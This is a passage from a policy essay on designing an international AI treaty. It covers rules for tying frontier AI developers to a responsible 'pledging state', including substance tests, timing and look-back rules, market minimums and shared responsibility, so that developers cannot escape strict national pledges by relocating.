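A treaty could let S pledge for the developer only if enough of the group's real work took place there. The American inversion rule, section 7874, sets its threshold at 25% of a group's activity. An AI version could measure the pay of technical staff, since the developer could pass a headcount test by hiring call-centre workers in S. If the group paid its technical staff $2 billion a year, staff earning $500 million of that total would have to work in S.

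The Marshall Islands supervises its ships well without any national tie to most of their owners or crews, so a serious objection to a test of substance is that it might exclude a small state with excellent inspectors. The objection is weaker for AI developers because a surveyor can examine a ship in any port, but investigating how a developer decided to release a model requires questioning its staff and reading its records. A state where the developer had no staff would depend on the developer's cooperation. Even so, the test would show that a state had some power over a developer, but not that it was willing to use it.

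The treaty should also specify what happens to a developer that fails. Denying benefits would not deter a company that wanted to escape a duty. It would be better to leave the developer registered in S but make B the pledging state, so that the developer always has one. Section 7874 does much the same for tax.

But B may have stayed outside the treaty, or may refuse to pledge for the developer. Other governments cannot make the pledge for B, just as Belgium could not make Canada continue its complaint on behalf of Barcelona Traction. The states where the developer sells its models would then have to act.

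### Who should decide?

S would earn fees or jobs from the developer, and B might be glad to be responsible for one fewer company, so neither should make the final decision on attribution. Lancieri and colleagues claim that technology companies have "captured" Ireland's privacy regulator. That is harsh, because a European board can overrule the regulator and has done so, but a treaty without such a board would depend entirely on the host state.

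*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions that meet and enforce common standards for AI regulation. A few major states could start it. Members would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and might also stop exporting AI chips to them. This would give small states a strong reason to supervise their developers properly.

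The full report, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, says that the organisation would certify states, "not firms or AI projects". The organisation could therefore conclude that S supervised developers badly, but it would not decide whether a particular developer belonged to S. A treaty would have to give that task to the organisation or to a separate panel.

Many governments would object to outsiders ruling on a company they considered vital to national security. The panel would need confidential records of ownership, pay and computing power, and might take years to decide. The treaty could keep B responsible until the panel approved a change, so that the developer gained nothing by delaying the case. But it could do little if a government refused to hand over the records.

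### Rules about timing

Suppose the developer finds halfway through training that its new model has dangerous abilities, and B's pledge requires it to stop. The developer should not be able to continue by switching to S. Barring developers from changing their pledging state during a training run would prevent this, but only if officials could tell when a run began and ended.

Ball and Ramakrishnan show how difficult it may be to tell when a training run has ended. Runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and future models may keep learning after release. If training never ends, the developer can never change its pledging state, even after a genuine move. But if the developer decides when a run has ended, it can change states through paperwork alone, as a shipowner might under the exception in Article 92.

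An official notice would give a clearer starting point. The EU already requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute will exceed 10^25 operations. A treaty could make the state that received such a notice responsible for the model until another state formally accepted responsibility, with a year's delay before the transfer. A developer could still delay its notice until it had moved, so the treaty would need penalties for late notices.

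A look-back period would cover developers that move just before a pledge takes effect. For example, the treaty could ignore any change of legal home in the previous three years unless the staff had moved as well. The US Treasury used a three-year period in the rule that stopped Pfizer's merger with Allergan.

Three years is a long time in AI, where Manus released its agent and agreed to a sale worth about $2 billion in the same year. A look-back period might catch a startup that moved to find investors before anyone had proposed a strict pledge, but it wouldn't affect a company founded in S, because there would be no move to ignore. A look-back period would be most useful alongside a rule based on incorporation, since the date of a paper move would hardly matter if the treaty went by where a group's people worked.

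### A minimum set by the market states

B and D could each require every developer selling in their markets to meet a minimum standard, whichever state pledged for that developer. Port states do something similar when they refuse to treat ships more favourably because of their flag. The EU's AI Act already works this way for models, including those offered through downloads, cloud services or other companies' applications.

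Suppose, as before, that a strict pledge (here B's) costs the developer $200 million a year and a light one (S's) costs $20 million. If B and D both demanded safety work costing $150 million, and the same work satisfied both, the developer would spend at least that much under either pledge. Moving to S would then save only $50 million instead of $180 million. That might still justify a paper subsidiary, but probably not a more expensive move.

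Separate minimums might not overlap so closely. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that countries differ over whom a developer must report to, what triggers a report, when it is due and what happens if the developer doesn't report. Some countries ban certain uses that others allow on conditions, so an agreement written for one approach may not fit the other. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a trade-off in which governments that reduce arbitrage may increase fragmentation.

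Treaty parties could prevent the fragmentation by agreeing on one set of minimum standards, but many governments hope to avoid negotiating common standards by choosing pledge-and-review. The set would probably have to be short, perhaps independent testing for a few severe dangers and prompt reporting of serious incidents.

### Could several states share responsibility?

A treaty could make every state with real power over the developer responsible, instead of a single pledging state. B could question the executives, C could inspect the data centre, and D could keep an unsafe model off its market. This arrangement would be very hard to exploit because, if the developer moved one part of its business, the other states would remain responsible.

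It could also lead to conflicting orders. C might order the developer to delete a dangerous model while B orders it to keep the model as evidence. B and C could both take credit for one cancelled training run, which is the kind of double counting that the Paris Agreement forbids.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the related problem of how to tell whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame for a violation. It suggests that a provider or host government could have a duty to report violations, since either would probably notice one sooner than an international inspector. This points to dividing responsibility among the states. B could be the lead state, so its pledge would cover the developer and its figures would include the developer. C would have to report what happened in the data centre, and D would control sales. An order to preserve or delete a model would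 have to go through B except in an emergency.

A lead state would reduce the conflicts, but the treaty would again need an attribution rule to determine that B was the lead. A mistake would matter less than it would with a single pledging state, because C and D would still have their own duties even if the developer somehow made S its lead state.

### What if the home state pledges very little?

All these safeguards depend on B having a stricter pledge than S. If B's pledge is just as weak, the developer has no need to move, and tying the developer firmly to B achieves almost nothing.

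The United States could be such a state. In August 2026 the advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three American states with laws on frontier safety frameworks, while Congress was still considering several bills. California's law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but according to the committee's analysis, it sets no particular standards for what they disclose. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI complains that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. A national pledge based on these laws would mostly oblige developers to publish documents.

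The United States might supervise its developers strictly while promising other countries very little. ARI also reports that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models, using criteria it has not specified. Other countries would have no way to hold the United States to standards it had never published.

Developers can also try to keep the pledge weak, which may be easier than moving. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that rivalry between countries makes lenient rules look patriotic. It quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government that state-level rules could harm American competitiveness and national security, and Google's request for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The companies may have been right that fifty sets of rules would be wasteful, but they could use the argument about rivalry just as well against a demanding national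 pledge.

Other countries could respond with the trade penalties that Trager and colleagues propose. These might work quickly against a small state, but using them against the United States would mean banning goods made with some of the world's most widely used AI and threatening to withhold chips from the country whose companies design most of them. A minimum standard for sales in D is more realistic, because the developer could meet it without any change in American policy. But the US government threatened countries with tariffs and visa restrictions for supporting a charge on ships' emissions, and it might do the same to protect its AI companies.

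D's minimum also depends on the developer wanting to sell there. If an American developer incorporated in the United States and trained and used its model only there, all five rules would point to the United States, and only its pledge would apply.
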